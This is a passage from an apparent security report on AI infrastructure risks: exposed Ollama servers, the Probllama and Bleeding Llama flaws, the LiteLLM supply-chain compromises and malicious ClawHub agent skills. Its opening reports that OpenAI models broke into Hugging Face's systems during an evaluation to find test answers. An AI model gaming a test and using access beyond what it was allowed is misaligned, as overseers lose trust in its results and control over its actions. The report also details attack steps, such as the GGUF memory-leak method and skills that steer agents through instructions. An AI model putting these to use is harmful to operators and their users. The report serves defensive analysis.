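All these precautions assume that Hugging Face delivers the files that the model's owner uploaded. According to OpenAI (2026), its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, looking for the solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and no hosted models were affected.

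Most users have to rely on Hugging Face's assurance about this. An organisation that had recorded the hashes of its models before July could download the files again and compare the hashes.

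## Exposed inference servers: Ollama on the open internet

Ollama, one of the most popular inference servers (programs that load and run models), doesn't require a password. Internet scans in 2025 and 2026 found tens of thousands of copies that strangers could reach. Ollama has also had two serious flaws, one that let outsiders take over the machine and another that let them read other people's conversations from its memory.

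### How a program for one computer became a network service

An inference server keeps the model's weights in memory, so several applications can share one loaded model. The applications send text and receive answers over a network connection, even when everything runs on one computer. Connections within a single computer use the address 127.0.0.1, which other machines can't reach.

According to Ollama's documentation, the program listens only at this address by default. A password would add little there, because anyone who can reach the server is already using the computer. But a large model needs an expensive graphics processor, so colleagues often want to share one machine. Changing one setting makes Ollama accept connections from other computers. The documentation also explains how to put Ollama behind a web server or a tunnel, which is a service that gives a local program a public web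 address. The sample web server configuration has no password either.

Ollama confirms that requests to the local server need no authentication. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) adds that the maintainers don't plan to change this.

Following a setup guide can also expose a server. *How to set up a provider*, a guide for the website software Drupal, tells users to open Ollama's port in the firewall and make the server listen on every network connection. Someone who does this on a rented machine with a public address may put the server on the internet when they only wanted to add a feature to a website.

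Sources disagree about whether Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from a data security company, says that it does, on all network interfaces. Containers, which package a program with everything it needs, may explain the disagreement. The command Ollama's documentation gives for starting its container opens the port to other machines, so many people may never have used the safer default.

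### What a stranger can do

Anyone who can reach an unprotected Ollama server can use the same functions as its owner:

| Functions | Normal use | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Show the version, the installed models and their settings | Look up known flaws in that version; read the operator's instructions to the model |
| Running a model | Answer prompts | Use the hardware for free, or keep it too busy for anyone else |
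| Managing models | Download, upload, create, copy and delete models | Steal or delete a fine-tuned model, or replace it with an altered one |
| Cloud models | Pass requests to larger models on Ollama's servers, if the owner has signed in | Use those models on the owner's account |

If the insurer's claims assistant ran on such a server, a dishonest claimant could read its instructions and learn which details make a claim look suspicious. A thief could copy the fine-tuned model and then search it at leisure for customer data it had memorised. An attacker could replace the model's chat template while keeping the model's name, which would have the same effect as the poisoned templates on Hugging Face.

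None of these functions shows other users' conversations, so a stranger would have to exploit a flaw in the software to read them. The server doesn't need to store conversations, because an application sends the conversation so far with each request.

*Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS, considers tools the most serious danger. It found that over 48% of exposed Ollama servers offered models that can call tools, and it describes such servers as able to execute code. This probably overstates the danger from the server itself. The application that sends a request to Ollama normally supplies the list of tools and runs them, while the model only writes out which one to use. A stranger who reaches only the server therefore doesn't get the insurer's tools, but access to the application around it would be much worse.

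### How many servers are exposed?

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, made the first large count. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 programs for running or building on language models. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 appeared to be Ollama. They sent requests to a sample of 384 Ollama servers, and 309 (80%) answered, even though the requests came from strangers.

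The journal version, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2026), sharply revised that figure. The 309 answers came from a sample of 877, and 175 of them were stock replies with no useful content. The team then tried all 155,423 servers, and 22,831 (14.7%) answered. Only about 32,000 of the total used Ollama's standard port, which is another reason to doubt that all the rest were ordinary Ollama servers.

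The number of servers that would run a model for a stranger is less certain. Only 299 responded to the request for generated text, but the true number is probably much higher, because such a request has to name an installed model and the team limited itself to harmless, read-only requests.

Later counts also vary widely:

| Source | Period | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Search engine, then a request to each server | 155,423 listed; 22,831 answered |
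| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | Repeated scans, adding up every server seen | 175,108, of which about 23,000 appeared often |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Continuous scans for servers without a password | 12,269 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not explained in its advisory | About 300,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days | Repeated measurements, added up | 152,137 |
| Shodan, another search engine | September 2026 | Current listings | Nearly 20,000 |

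The last two figures come from *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026). Xu and colleagues' count, published in 2026, is the newest of the long-term studies.

The counts differ mostly because the studies use different methods. Studies that add up every server they see over most of a year find 150,000 to 175,000, while those that count servers reachable at about the same time find 12,000 to 23,000. Cyera's figure of 300,000 fits neither group and is probably much too high as a count of servers exposed at once.

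Long-term counts are inflated because many machines change their internet addresses. A home computer that gets a new address every month could appear as 12 servers in a year. In SentinelLABS's data, 36% of servers appeared only once. Scans also count decoys and programs that merely look like Ollama.

Scans miss servers that are switched off at the time or inside a company's network, and may miss those behind a tunnel or on an unusual port. They also can't reliably identify who owns a server. SentinelLABS traced about a third of the servers to the largest cloud companies and another third to telephone and home internet networks, but a hobbyist can rent a cloud machine and an employee can run a company's model at home. So nobody knows how many of these servers belong to organisations.

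### What attackers did to four decoys

Elzer and colleagues studied attackers with honeypots, fake servers set up to record what visitors do. Their honeypots imitated Ollama's replies, including realistic delays, but had no model behind them. The simple version always gave the same answers, while a fuller one remembered changes visitors made, did basic arithmetic and repeated words on request. The team ran one of each on cloud machines in Frankfurt and another pair on a university network, from 29 June to 20 September 2026.

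In 84 days the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses:

| Kind of request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Running a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most visitors were only scanning, and some were legitimate services such as Shodan. About three-quarters of the requests to run a model were tests in which the sender asked for simple arithmetic, asked the model to repeat or reverse some text, or just said hello. If these tests count as scanning, then scanning made up nearly 94% of the traffic.

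Request counts are also a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total, while a typical visitor sent two or three.

The remaining traffic included clear attacks. In 55 requests, visitors gave file paths in place of a model's name to try to reach files such as those containing passwords or cloud credentials. Others tried to install cryptocurrency miners. In another 27 requests, visitors tried to change a model's instructions so that it would tell users about a flaw in their system and ask for a Bitcoin donation. In 29 cases, a visitor tried to create a model under the name of an official one.

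Vandalism was rare, with only six requests to delete a model. Visitors asked for openly harmful text just 19 times, but made 501 requests to download models altered to stop refusing prompts.

The decoys probably attracted less serious misuse than a real server would. Someone who wants free computing power will first check that the server works, and the simple decoys couldn't even do a sum. The visitor would then leave before sending any real work, so the study can't show how often attackers exploit genuine servers.

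### Theft of computing time

When a stranger uses an open server, its owner pays for the electricity and hardware. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable servers that were available 87% of the time on average, which makes them useful for producing spam or phishing emails in bulk. A hosted provider might notice such use and close the account, but often nobody monitors a forgotten server.

Xcitium's *The Alarming Reality* describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign in which criminals found exposed model servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them at a discount. The security company Pillar Security discovered and named the campaign.

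The honeypots may have recorded something similar. In 172 requests, visitors told the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, two much stronger models. Elzer and colleagues treat this as role-playing, but a reseller may have been passing off small models on other people's machines as expensive ones.

The theft would also disrupt the insurer's own work. By default, Ollama processes one request at a time for each model and lets up to 512 wait. If a stranger filled that queue with long requests, claims handlers would get slow answers or error messages.

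### Probllama

Everything described so far uses Ollama's normal functions, whereas Probllama (CVE-2024-37032) was a flaw in the function that downloads models. An attacker could make Ollama download a model from any server, including their own. That server could then supply a file path where Ollama expected an identifier, and Ollama would write a file to that path. By choosing the right file, the attacker could run their own code on the machine.

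BeyondMachines, a security news site, rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10 and reports that version 0.1.34 fixed it on 7 May 2024. *Ollama Critical Flaw in Open-Source AI Server Affects 1,000 Vulnerable Instances* (Apostol, 2024) reports that more than 1,000 vulnerable servers were still reachable on 10 June. Without the total number of exposed servers at the time, we can't tell what share of owners had updated. In 2026, the honeypots still received attempts to exploit a similar path flaw from 2024 in the upload function.

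### Bleeding Llama

Cyera published the second flaw, CVE-2026-7482, on 5 May 2026. It affects all versions before 0.17.1, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), and lets an outsider read parts of the server's memory in three steps:

1. The attacker uploads a GGUF file whose header says that a tensor is much larger than the data in the file.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a quantised model from it. Ollama doesn't compare the header with the real amount of data, so it reads past the end into whatever is next in its memory and saves this in the new model as if it were weights.
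3. The attacker tells Ollama to upload the new model to the attacker's own server, and looks through it for readable text.

For example, if the header declares a million 16-bit numbers and the file contains only a thousand, Ollama reads almost two megabytes of unrelated memory. This could include other users' prompts, the operator's instructions, and passwords or keys the server received at startup. At the insurer, it could include a doctor's letter a handler had just submitted. The attacker can't choose what is in that part of memory, but can repeat the attack.

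The fix makes Ollama check the declared size against the actual data, as the safetensors loader does.

Cyera rates the severity at 9.1, while SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* gives 9.3. Both cite 300,000 servers, but that is an estimate of all exposed Ollama servers, including those that already had the fix. Cyera's advisory has no figure for how many owners had updated.

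NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, dates the corrected version to 25 February, ten weeks before the announcement. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Windows and macOS, but on Linux, the usual system for servers, someone has to run the installer again. NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates because the updater had separate flaws that Ollama had not yet fixed.

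The honeypots provide little evidence about whether criminals used Bleeding Llama. One visitor tried to create a model from something called "gguf header overflow", which may have been a test for a flaw of this kind. But the honeypots don't appear to have offered the file upload needed for the first step of the attack, so they could have missed real attempts.

### One unsafe pattern in several servers

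Larger organisations often use other inference servers, such as vLLM, that can spread a model over many processors. The parts of such a server exchange messages, and in 2025 Oligo Security reported that several of these programs sent them in pickle format. Reading a pickle message can run code, just as loading a pickle model file can, so anyone who could send a message to the right port could take control of the server. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the library that carries the messages.

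Oligo first found the problem in Meta's software for running Llama models and reported it in September 2024. Meta quickly replaced pickle with JSON, a plain text format that can't contain instructions, but other projects had already copied the unsafe code, in some cases line for line. The Hacker News (2025) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, vLLM and SGLang among those affected. According to the reporter Sharma, vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server have fixed it.

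Meta's correction did not fix the copies of its code. When a program uses a shared package, an inventory will show that the package needs updating, and the developers can install the corrected version. Copied code has no such link to the original, so somebody has to find and fix each copy separately. An insurer that moved from Meta's server to vLLM after the first report could have ended up with the same flaw.

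Sharma reports that Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of them belonging to inference servers. That doesn't mean that thousands of inference servers were vulnerable, because many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ safely.

### Would a firewall and a password solve the problem?

Most of this is arguably ordinary misconfiguration. DeepSeek left a database open in much the same way, and administrators have made such mistakes with other software for decades. A firewall that blocked outside connections would have kept out the honeypots' visitors and stopped attacks from the internet that used Probllama or Bleeding Llama.

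There is also evidence that requiring a password reduces exposure. Hou and colleagues tested Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with Ollama and that normally requires a login, and only 7 of 37,242 installations answered their requests. The rate for Ollama was more than 700 times as high. The comparison isn't exact, because the two programs have different functions, but it suggests that a safe default protects servers better than a warning in the documentation.

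The objection is weaker inside a company's network. CSO Online's *Ollama vulnerability highlights danger of AI frameworks with unrestricted access* (2026) points out that Bleeding Llama also threatens servers that only local machines can reach. An infected laptop or a curious employee could exploit it. A password shared by all the insurer's staff would not have stopped one employee from using the flaw to read a colleague's prompts. To prevent this, the insurer would have to let ordinary users run models but not create or upload them. Ollama has no such permissions, so other software in front of it would have to enforce them.

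A password on the port that users log in to may also leave other ports unprotected. The ShadowMQ flaw, for example, was in the separate connection between a server's own parts. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop a tunnel, because the tunnel program connects outwards from inside the network.

The insurer first has to know that the embedded servers exist. By Wiz's count, software with a model inside is common, though only some of it includes a server that listens on the network. A firewall that blocks everything by default protects even unrecorded servers in the office, but not an employee's laptop at home or a cloud machine that a department rented for itself.

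The insurer also can't always install a fix itself. If its document scanner contains an old version of Ollama, replacing that version may break the scanner, so the insurer has to wait for the vendor's update. Meanwhile, the insurer can block other machines from connecting to the scanner's Ollama server, if the scanner still works without those connections.

The insurer can look for such servers by scanning its network from the inside for programs that respond like Ollama. The scan will miss servers that accept connections only from their own machine, which are also the hardest to attack from elsewhere, and it may miss servers on unusual ports. For those, the insurer has to ask the vendor which inference server the product contains and how quickly the vendor passes on security fixes.

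## The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

An organisation that only calls hosted models has no inference server to protect, but it may run a gateway, which holds its keys to several model providers. BerriAI's LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026, with about 168,000 recorded downloads in total. Between the two attacks, criminals exploited flaws in the gateway itself.

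### What a gateway holds

Suppose the insurer uses Claude for its claims assistant, an OpenAI model for customer letters and Gemini for translation. Each application sends its requests to the gateway with a key that works only there. The gateway checks that key, replaces it with the provider's key, forwards the request and records the cost. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), LiteLLM stores the provider keys together in a database, so someone who breaks into the gateway server gets all of them. The intruder can also read whatever passes through the gateway, including doctors' letters.

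A gateway has security advantages too. Without one, every application needs its own copy of a provider key, and a developer may leave a copy in a forgotten file. A gateway also lets the insurer cut off a single application or limit its spending without changing the provider's key. But it stores several keys together, and that collection is far more valuable to a thief than the scattered copies were, so the insurer gains only if it protects the gateway better than it protected the copies.

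Keys can also leak from a gateway by accident. LiteLLM reported on 18 March that its gateway, when used with some custom content filters, could log the keys in users' requests in plain text. Anyone with access to the monitoring software that received those logs could read the keys.

LiteLLM also comes as a package that developers build into their Python programs. Both attackers exploited this by uploading their own versions of the package to PyPI, the public repository from which most developers install Python packages.

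### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack started with Trivy, a free program from the company Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. The Hacker News (2026) and LiteLLM's own reports describe the chain of events:

1. A criminal group called TeamPCP had already broken into Aqua's systems. Aqua replaced its stolen credentials but missed some, so the group kept its access.
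2. On 19 March the group published a malicious version of Trivy. It also moved the labels of nearly all the versions of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, so that developers who asked for an old version got malicious code.
3. LiteLLM's build system, which tests new code and packages it for release, ran Trivy as a safety check. The malicious Trivy copied the token (a long password for programs) that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.
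4. On 24 March the group used this token to upload two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean.
5. On each machine that ran them, the malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer name three causes. The build system always fetched the newest Trivy, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials in that environment. The scanner did not need access to the publishing token. Correcting any one of the three causes would probably have stopped the attack at step 3.

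In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's own program file. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so running any Python program on the machine set off the malware, even if that program did not use LiteLLM.

A flaw in the malware led to the attack's discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until a developer's computer ran out of memory. The developer first suspected a runaway coding agent. If the attackers had tested the malware better, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

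### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two versions were online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. *LiteLLM Hack*, from FutureSearch, the company where the developer worked, gives 46 minutes. Both figures must be too short, because FutureSearch's separate timeline of its investigation shows that a fresh download at 11:58, 79 minutes after the upload, still contained the malware.

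The best figure for the time from upload to quarantine is two and a half hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which puts the quarantine at about 13:11. PyPI ran the servers and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own delay. The report also places the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is exactly when FutureSearch wrote to PyPI.

The longer period also explains why FutureSearch counted about 47,000 downloads and PyPI counted over 119,000. Those counts equal roughly 1,000 downloads a minute over 46 minutes and 780 a minute over 152 minutes, so FutureSearch seems to have counted only the first part of the attack.

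PyPI used the downloads to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or some 258,000 in two and a half hours. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000, or 46%, and PyPI gives a range of 40% to 50%. Much of this traffic comes from automated systems that reinstall their packages many times a day, so these percentages don't measure the share of organisations that were careless.

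The official Docker image, a ready-made container with the gateway inside, was safe in March because LiteLLM had pinned each package in it to a specific version. An insurer that ran the gateway this way would have avoided the compromise, unless one of its developers had also installed the Python package.

### Who the March victims were

The often reported figure of 2,500 organisations exposed in the attack comes from the security company CloudSEK, which obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured and worked out whose machines they came from. The organisations named include Nvidia, Siemens and Deloitte. The Hacker News points out that this is not a count of victims, because an organisation's presence on the list doesn't show that anyone used its stolen credentials.

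A second company, Hudson Rock, found 433,909 files linked to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* treats this as confirmation of CloudSEK's result. The two file counts are so similar that both companies probably analysed the same material. If so, the second count confirms the arithmetic but adds little evidence.

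Both articles also count the 434,000 files as 434,000 "pipelines", or automated build systems. But CloudSEK told The Hacker News that one file corresponds to roughly one job, and a single build system may run hundreds of jobs a day.

Few organisations have confirmed any damage. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. Two other break-ins in the wider campaign came through Trivy, so they are not evidence of harm from LiteLLM. Checkmarx lost control of some of its GitHub repositories, and someone copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account.

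### Flaws in the gateway itself

After the March attack, LiteLLM hired outside auditors and began paying researchers who reported flaws. On 27 March Dholakia and Jaff wrote that, as far as their investigation showed, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. This turned out to be wrong. Some of the flaws that LiteLLM and Wiz announced over the next six months did not require a login, and at least one had been in the software since before the March attack:

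| Flaw | Announced | What an attacker could do | What the attacker needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030 | 3 April | Get past the login | A gateway with an optional login method switched on |
| CVE-2026-30623 | 21 April | Run commands on the server | Any valid key to the gateway |
| CVE-2026-42208 | 29 April | Send commands to the gateway's database | A connection to the gateway |
| CVE-2026-48710 | 1 June | Use administrators' functions without logging in | A gateway with a particular combination of settings |
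| CVE-2026-59822 | 9 September | Open a session with a made-up token | A connection to the gateway |
| CVE-2026-59821 | 9 September | Run code with full control of the server | A valid login |

CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in the step that checks a user's key, according to LiteLLM. The gateway looks up each key in its database, so an attacker without a valid key could send a database command instead. The same database may hold the keys to every provider. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of its public listing.

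CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, as exploited. Wiz set up decoy gateways and recorded attacks on them, including attempts to steal credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Many attackers wouldn't have needed to exploit a software flaw. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a Wiz scan of about 3,000 gateways exposed to the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key, which gives administrator control, or required no key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) gives the exact figures as 294 of 3,074. Scans have found far more open Ollama servers, but an intruder in a gateway can spend its owner's money at several providers. In Wiz's tests, an intruder could also reach the owner's cloud account from the gateway.

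LiteLLM's long list of known flaws doesn't prove that it is worse than other gateways. More of its flaws come to light because its source code is public, it pays for reports of flaws, and it has had several outside reviews. Coding agents have also made flaws easier to find, and the Wiz team used one, Anthropic's Claude Code, to work through LiteLLM's code. An insurer that chose a gateway with no published flaws might be choosing one that nobody had examined.

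### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM published several explanations while it was still investigating the October attack. It first thought the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of one of LiteLLM's own gateways. Its final account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), corrects this and traces the attack to a mistake in May.

LiteLLM had built an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes on GitHub. On 27 May someone published a configuration file that contained the system's master key. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and added the key to a list of keys to revoke. But nobody revoked it, so it still worked for anyone who had copied it.

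The agents needed a GitHub login to propose their changes. LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. A separate account that could only propose changes would have been enough, and much less useful to a thief.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | The master key appears in a public file; staff remove the file but don't revoke the key |
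| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the agent system and takes the owner's GitHub token |
| After 10 October | The attacker uses LiteLLM's build system to steal the tokens of two engineers |
| Week of 21 October | LiteLLM relaxes its approval rule for new releases |
| 21 October, 11:39 | LiteLLM's pipeline publishes the malicious version 1.107.0 |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of it |
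| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying out stolen cloud credentials |

The attacker first proposed an ordinary change that would make the pipeline fetch its code from a malicious repository, but the target repository's strict approval rules blocked it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off those rules and made the change. After that, the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

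It was still before five in the morning in California. LiteLLM learned of the release after about 80 minutes, nearly the same time it took for the first complaint to reach PyPI in March. The Docker images took longer to remove than the package because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them.

The new malware was more thorough than the March version. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), it stole passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database, among other things. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that it also installed a backdoor. Both the stealer and the backdoor ran every time Python started. Users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version.

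Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is about 470 a minute over 104 minutes, compared with 780 a minute in March. The rate may have been lower because more users had locked LiteLLM to a specific version after the first attack, but PyPI and Wiz may also have counted differently. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in connected with the release. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

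### Why the hardening after March did not prevent it

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after March. It separated testing, security scans and publishing, so that a malicious scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. It replaced its permanent PyPI token with PyPI's Trusted Publisher system, which lets a project's GitHub pipeline publish releases using a short-lived credential from PyPI. It also began to sign its Docker images, so users could check where they came from.

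| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Malicious security scanner | Exposed key to an agent system |
| Stolen credential that mattered | Token for publishing on PyPI | GitHub tokens of the owner and two engineers |
| Who built and uploaded the release | The attackers | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious for over two and a half hours |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
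| Recorded downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |

These changes would have stopped the March attack, which bypassed the pipeline. In October the attacker took control of the pipeline, which then obtained its own valid credential and signed the malicious release as usual. The signature was genuine, but it identified only the pipeline that built the file.

A Trusted Publisher removes a token that someone could steal, but whoever controls the project on GitHub can still publish. The owner's GitHub account had therefore become the most important thing to protect, and LiteLLM had left a token for it in an experimental side project. GitHub asks for a second proof of identity at login, but this token had been issued after that step, so the attacker never had to provide one.

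The approval rule also depended on those accounts. Normally an engineer had to start a release and a special account, tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. That week LiteLLM let any two engineers start and approve releases because it wanted to publish corrections more often. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the normal rule if LiteLLM had kept it. Removing the rule would have been more conspicuous, but that would have helped only if somebody was watching. The attacker had already switched off another repository's protections, and nobody stopped the release.

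Outside certification didn't prevent the attack either. According to its list of announcements, LiteLLM published an updated SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's assessment of its security controls, on 8 September. By then the exposed key had been valid for more than three months. The audit may not have covered an experimental project, so an insurer relying on such a report as evidence of a supplier's security should ask which systems it covers.

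LiteLLM later revoked tokens across all its systems, and since 15 November it has signed releases without a permanently stored key. That leaves attackers one fewer secret to steal. But someone who hijacked the pipeline again could still get it to sign a malicious version, so tighter control over who can change the pipeline matters more.

### What thieves do with provider keys

Both versions of the malware collected keys for AI services along with other data. The March version read the settings where programs commonly store their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. According to Jensen and Wang, the October attacker searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to model providers.

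Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was using stolen Amazon credentials to check which AI models each account could reach. Wiz recognised this as the start of LLMjacking, in which criminals run models on someone else's account at the owner's expense. Criminals have similarly resold access to open Ollama servers, but a stolen provider key gives access to much stronger models than most people run on their own machines.

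A thief who has the provider's key can bypass the gateway, including the insurer's spending limits and logs there. Only the provider can see these requests, and they come with a valid key. The insurer therefore needs a spending limit at the provider as well. If the insurer has a fine-tuned model there, the thief may also be able to query it and try to extract customer details from its training data.

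Stolen keys keep working until their owner revokes them. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use credentials from the March campaign long after the theft. TechRadar reports that in August the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of them and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

Aqua, this unnamed organisation and LiteLLM each knew that outsiders might have their credentials, but none of them replaced every one. Both LiteLLM attacks depended on this failure, since TeamPCP got into Trivy's releases with access that Aqua hadn't cut off. Revoking a key is hard because every program that uses it stops working until someone gives it a new one, and a large organisation may not know which programs those are. An insurer with a list of its keys and the programs that use them could replace them all in an afternoon.

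### How typical is LiteLLM?

The technique is not specific to AI. PyPI says that most malware on its site arrives in new packages, often with misleading names, whereas TeamPCP added its malware to packages that many people already used. In the same campaign, TeamPCP also compromised telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. The malware stayed online there for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than in LiteLLM.

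In May another campaign put malware into more than 170 JavaScript packages on npm and two packages on PyPI. One of the two was Mistral's package for calling its hosted models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral without using that package. An insurer that used Mistral's package instead of a gateway could have installed the malware on the day of the attack.

LiteLLM is an unusually attractive target, though, because people and programs install it 15 to 20 million times a week, often on machines that hold keys to several providers. A less widely used package with the same weaknesses might never interest a group like TeamPCP.

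LiteLLM also reaches many people who never chose to install it. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM and so install it automatically. Of these, 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious March versions. An insurer that installed a tool for building agents might have installed LiteLLM too, without anyone there having heard of it.

Package authors have good reason to accept a range of LiteLLM versions, because two packages that each required a different exact version couldn't be installed together. The 88% therefore doesn't mean that so many developers were negligent. The organisation that runs the finished application is better placed to set exact versions. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages depend on. An insurer with a lock file from before 24 March would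 have kept its old version of LiteLLM throughout the attack.

### Whether to update at once or wait

A lock file also keeps old flaws in place. On 15 October, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported new flaws in the gateway and advice to install the fix immediately. Six days later, the newest version of LiteLLM was malware. An administrator who had responded to the earlier report by turning on automatic updates could have installed it.

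PyPI suggests waiting, for example for three days, before installing any new release. This would have prevented both attacks, since PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours. But attackers began to exploit the SQL injection flaw within 36 hours, so waiting three days to install the fix could leave a gateway open to attack. PyPI therefore advises making exceptions for security fixes, which means somebody has to read the announcements and decide which releases qualify.

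To give its users more time, LiteLLM has since November released fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them, because attackers with AI agents can quickly work out a flaw from its fix. On 23 November it announced that the security company Trail of Bits had finished reviewing its code and that the resulting fixes would follow over three to four weeks. Until then, users of the public version may be running software with serious flaws that LiteLLM already knows about.

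A three-day delay is much less risky if the insurer's gateway accepts connections only from the insurer's own applications, because an outsider then can't reach a newly announced flaw directly. That restriction wouldn't have stopped the malicious releases, whose malware was already inside the network and sent the stolen keys out. To block that traffic, the insurer would also have to limit the addresses that the gateway can contact, which is practical for a server that needs to reach only three model providers.

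## Add-ons for agents: malicious skills on ClawHub

A language model can only write text. To look up a policy or send an email, it needs software that acts on that text, and the two together make an agent. Developers extend agents with add-ons that other people wrote, and each one brings in a new supplier. In February 2026 the security company Koi checked all 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub, the public registry for an agent called OpenClaw, and found that 341 were malicious. Most of them spread ordinary password-stealing malware. Some later malicious add-ons contained no malware and did harm through plain instructions to the agent.

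### How an agent gets its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting a model to its tools. A company that wants agents to use its database runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and carries out requests. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* found MCP servers in at least 80% of cloud environments, and 5% had one open to the internet. The danger of an open server depends on what its tools can do and whether it requires a login.

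A skill is a simpler kind of add-on, a folder with a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts. When the agent uses a skill, it loads the instructions into its prompt, and these may direct it to run the scripts, or any other tool, with the agent's own permissions (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*). A skill's code runs on the user's computer with all the user's rights, whereas MCP code runs on a separately administered server (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*).

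A malicious skill can therefore do everything that the malicious LiteLLM packages did. It can also do harm without any code, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, whereas the sender of the EchoLeak email had to trick Copilot into following instructions.

The agent may also choose the add-on. It selects an installed skill for a task largely from its author's description, and some agents also install new skills. Koi (2026) wrote its report in the voice of an OpenClaw agent named Alex, which regularly downloaded skills from ClawHub. A malicious skill with a misleading description may therefore be installed or used without deceiving a person.

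### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is a free assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messages. Koi attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills had professional-looking documentation, but its prerequisites section told the user to install another program first.

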